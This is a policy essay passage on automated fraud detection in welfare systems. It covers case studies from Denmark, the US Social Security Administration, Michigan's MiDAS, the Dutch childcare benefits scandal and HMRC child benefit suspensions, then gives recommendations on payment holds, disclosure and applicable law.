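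Denmark has used a model to find people who moved abroad while still receiving benefits. Fortune (2024) reports Amnesty International's finding that 90% of the cases the model led to were not fraud. A check that is right one time in ten can still be a reasonable way to decide whom to ask, as long as the agency doesn't treat a flag as a finding of fraud. In Minnesota, a contractor now uses software to look for unusual Medicaid bills. An official there makes the same distinction between a flag and a finding in Government Technology's *Minnesota Uses Artificial Intelligence to Fight AI Fraud*, and argues that the state shouldn't reject imperfect tools while fraudsters use them.

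People also confuse the share of calls that are fraudulent with the share of fraud that involves calls. In March 2025, an engineer at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, said on television that 40% of calls to the Social Security Administration (SSA) to change bank details came from fraudsters. According to Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025), 40% was actually the share of the agency's direct deposit fraud that was associated with phone calls. If 500,000 people call to change their details and 400 of them are fraudsters, those 400 could make up 40% of all such fraud but less than 0.1% of the calls.

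### A three-day hold on telephone claims

In April 2025, after senior politicians had repeated assertions like this one, SSA began holding benefit claims made by telephone for three days to check them. It flagged fewer than 1% of more than 110,000 claims and found two that were probably fraudulent. The checks slowed retirement claim processing by 25%, and an internal document described a "degradation of public service". SSA dropped the hold in May, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025).

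When it announced the checks, the Social Security Administration (2025) said they would protect beneficiaries and streamline the service. A spokesperson later told Fortune (2025) that the agency's fraud measures had helped avoid $19.9 million in losses, but that figure came from separate checks on changes to bank details. The spokesperson also told Nextgov/FCW that up to 72% of people whose transactions were flagged did not try again. The spokesperson took this as a strong sign that many attempts weren't legitimate, but some of these people may have been honest claimants who gave up.

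Finding two probable frauds in 110,000 claims doesn't prove that fraud was that rare, because the software may have missed some and the check may have deterred others. But SSA had little evidence that the hold was worth the delay, and was right to end it.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. According to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%.

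The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier stage of the review. By that stage, the agency had looked at 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

Human involvement may have prevented some mistakes, but the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so the cases with and without human involvement may have differed from the start. Investigators may also have followed the computer out of automation bias, but the agency's method was at fault too. In an interim review of cases with some staff involvement, 72% of the reversals concerned wages that the agency had averaged over a whole quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

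Suppose someone earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost the job and then truthfully claimed benefits. Averaging the $6,500 over the quarter's 13 weeks makes it look as if the person earned $500 every week, even while claiming benefits. An investigator who accepted that average would have made the same mistake as the computer.

The state had adopted MiDAS to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue. The agency said in its defence that most people whose findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not intended fraud. This is hard to reconcile with the interim review, though it covered only some of the cases. Even where there was an overpayment, an honest mistake did not justify a fraud penalty, which state law set at 400% (Associated Press, 2017). The agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million, and claimants later won a separate $20 million settlement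 (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024).

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays allowances for rent, health insurance and childcare in monthly advances. The government defended this system in a 2013 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The system paid about 9 million allowances a year, worth some €12 billion, and the data needed to validate them arrived only after the year had ended. The government argued that a system of that size had to rely largely on trust.

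Criminal gangs exploited that trust by paying people from Bulgaria for their identity details and bank cards, then claiming allowances in their names, according to another letter to the Tweede Kamer (2013). The government issued 4,136 recovery demands to 805 Bulgarians, according to *Rapportage naar aanleiding van toeslagendebat van 15 januari 2014* (2014). In a Tweede Kamer debate, a member put the cost of all the allowance fraud discovered by then at €95 million.

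In 2013, the Dutch tax authority introduced a risk model that treated applicants' nationality as a risk factor, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). By February 2014, it was withholding 3,500 allowances because of risk selection, according to draft minutes of its anti-fraud managers, *Notulen MT Fraudebestrijding* (2014). A parliamentary inquiry's report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), later found that officials had treated people who made small mistakes as fraudsters, and that the money recovered gave officials a reason to look for more fraud "even where none existed".

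The inquiry saw the outcry over the Bulgarian fraud as one reason for the harsher approach, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Some of the wrongful accusations dated from years earlier, so it can't be the only reason. The government reasonably defended paying in advance, but that doesn't justify demanding large repayments from parents who had made small mistakes. Some of them fell into serious debt, and some lost custody of their children.

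By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion on putting things right, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). That is more than 70 times the €95 million of fraud.

Some of that money may have gone to the wrong people. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a newspaper's claim that at least 20,000 recipients were not victims. Many had qualified because the tax authority supposedly stopped their allowance without writing to them first, but its records list such letters. The responsible minister rejects the claim in the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), saying the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied. She also refuses to reassess every case, because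 that would leave parents uncertain again, so the true number may never be known. An agency that stops payments should keep its letters and the replies so that it can later tell whom it wronged.

### British families who had not emigrated

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. It may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it can miss a move abroad. In 2024 it tried to close this gap by using Home Office travel data to find claimants who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Staff first removed from the list people whose payroll records showed they were still working in Britain. HMRC then investigated 3,656 claimants and found 61% ineligible.

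HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025 and made it worse, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC had no experienced staff available and thought the payroll check too complicated for temporary staff, so it moved the check to the end of the process. It sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to people who had travelled to European Economic Area countries. The travel data now covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the expansion had begun. As in the pilot, it stopped payments before asking families to explain.

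HMRC suspended child benefit payments to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026 it had found 38% ineligible and cleared 59%, or about 14,000 families. It could have cleared 5,327 of them using payroll records it already held. The travel data included trips that people had booked but not taken. One family had stayed at home because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Others had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home across the land border from Ireland.

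Neither percentage is exact. HMRC eventually let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which may have cleared some who had left. It also ended payments to people who didn't reply, and some of them may have been eligible.

HMRC had expected honest families to face a small administrative burden, and preferred this to asking every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility. It says staff, not software, decided each suspension. It also points to few complaints, compensation of only £3,200 in total, and estimated savings of £60 million.

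HMRC could have made nearly all of these substantial savings without stopping payments first. At the 2026-27 rate of £27.05 a week for a first child, another month of benefit costs about £117. Paying that to the 9,010 claimants found ineligible would have cost roughly £1.1 million if each had one child. Since March 2026, HMRC has given people at least a month to reply before it suspends payments.

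### From finding a gap to closing it

An agency should first use an audit sample to estimate how many claims exploit the gap. If the estimate is about 50 a year, a check that flags 50,000 people is out of proportion. The agency should also look for a fix that honest claimants would not notice, such as comparing claims with records it already holds.

Next, it has to choose between holding flagged payments and paying them while it checks. Let *s* be the share of flags that are right, *L* the money the agency could not recover if it paid a false claim, and *D* the harm that a delay does to an honest claimant. Holding the payment makes sense when

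*sL* > (1 − *s*)*D*

If *L* is £1,000, the original check in the table justifies a hold only when the delay does less than about £90 of harm to an honest claimant. For the check with a tenth of the false alarms, the limit is about £900. *D* is hard to estimate because the same delay may be a nuisance to one family and make another lose its home. *L* depends on the attacker. An agency can often recover an overpayment from a family it knows, but money paid to someone using a stolen identity is usually gone, which favours a hold.

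Every hold needs a time limit, after which the agency pays unless a named official records a reason to extend the hold. HMRC couldn't calculate the average time it took to restore payments. Roughly 1,000 of the families it eventually cleared, or about 7%, still had no decision at the end of December, two months after HMRC stopped opening new cases.

The agency should tell claimants which fact it doubts and what evidence would settle it. For example, it might write that it has a record of a flight to Spain in May but none of a return, and ask for proof of the journey home. Such a request is easier to answer than 70 questions, and the reply is easier to check. HMRC has since shortened its first form and asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four.

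An appeal should go to someone who did not make the decision and who can restore payment at once. The agency should also review some unappealed cases itself, because it can't treat a failure to appeal as an admission of fraud. In Michigan, appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases, while the agency reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed.

A quick review should be able to restore a payment, but its refusals should not be final. In the Dutch compensation scheme, 14,805 parents failed a quick first test but were recognised as victims after a full assessment. By the end of 2025, courts had ordered the scheme's administrators 17,937 times to decide by a deadline, and the administrators had missed the deadline 14,083 times, according to the Tweede Kamer.

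The agency should also start small and decide in advance what result would end the measure. If it expects 8% of flags to be right, the first 500 flags should uncover about 40 false claims. If they uncover only 15, it should stop and find out why. HMRC opened a few hundred cases a week at first, but was opening thousands a week before it knew how the early ones had turned out. Its busiest week, with 5,240 new cases, began on 20 October, just after it realised that something was wrong. HMRC restarted in 2026 with 50 cases a week.

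A check may also find little because it deters attackers. The agency can test this by dropping the check for a random group of claims, then auditing a sample from that group and a sample from the claims still being checked. If false claims are equally rare in both groups, the check is probably not worth keeping. However, attackers who can't tell which claims are exempt may be deterred from filing false claims in either group, so the test could understate deterrence.

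### Secret rules and published ones

A letter that explains why a claim was flagged helps an honest claimant respond, but it may also help a dishonest one avoid the next flag. Agencies and their critics disagree about how much to reveal.

Agencies can most easily defend secrecy about an exact threshold. Knowing the rent above which an officer reviews a claim does little for honest tenants, but it is all a fraudster needs to avoid review. Colombia's poverty scores bunched at the cutoff once local officials knew the formula. A published threshold can reach every attacker in a day, while the agency may need months to replace the model behind it.

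The best argument for disclosure is that people can't correct a mistake they can't see. A Michigan claimant who knew that the agency had averaged a quarter's wages could have answered with payslips for the weeks worked. Secrecy can also leave courts unable to judge a system. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) describes a Dutch case in which the court never received the government's risk model and warned that the model might discriminate by social class or migrant status. Outsiders rarely get to test such models. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a group of investigative journalists, contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam agreed to share the code behind its fraud model. The city handed over the model itself only when faced with possible court action.

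The rules on who is entitled to a benefit must be public. Whether the rules on whom to check can stay secret depends largely on what happens to claimants who are flagged. If the agency keeps paying while it asks a flagged claimant for more information, a secret threshold does little harm to an honest person. Once the agency stops payment or alleges fraud, it owes the claimant the facts behind its decision.

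An agency can tell claimants which facts are in dispute without revealing their scores or the threshold. It can publish the kinds of data it uses and the share of its flags that prove correct, and give auditors and courts the whole model in confidence. If it also reviews some claims at random, a leaked threshold is less useful to fraudsters.

Some cities publish registers of the algorithms they use. De Troya and colleagues cite research showing that these registers reveal too little or are too technical for most citizens, and that critics would rather direct the information to watchdogs and oversight bodies. Registers can still prompt an agency to review its own systems. But a watchdog's report may come too late for someone whose rent is due this week, so disclosure to experts can't replace an explanation to the claimant.

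### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The people who oversee such a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias and to override or stop the system. The system must also be robust and, where appropriate, include measures against inputs designed to make a model err. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits, so agencies need to confirm which date applies. The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes software that detects financial fraud.

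EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In one Austrian case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the software used their data to reach the result, and that a mathematical formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

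An April 2025 memorandum from the White House's budget office, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Federal agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them and provide human oversight. They must also give people a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless they obtained a waiver. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it would not apply directly to a state system such as MiDAS.
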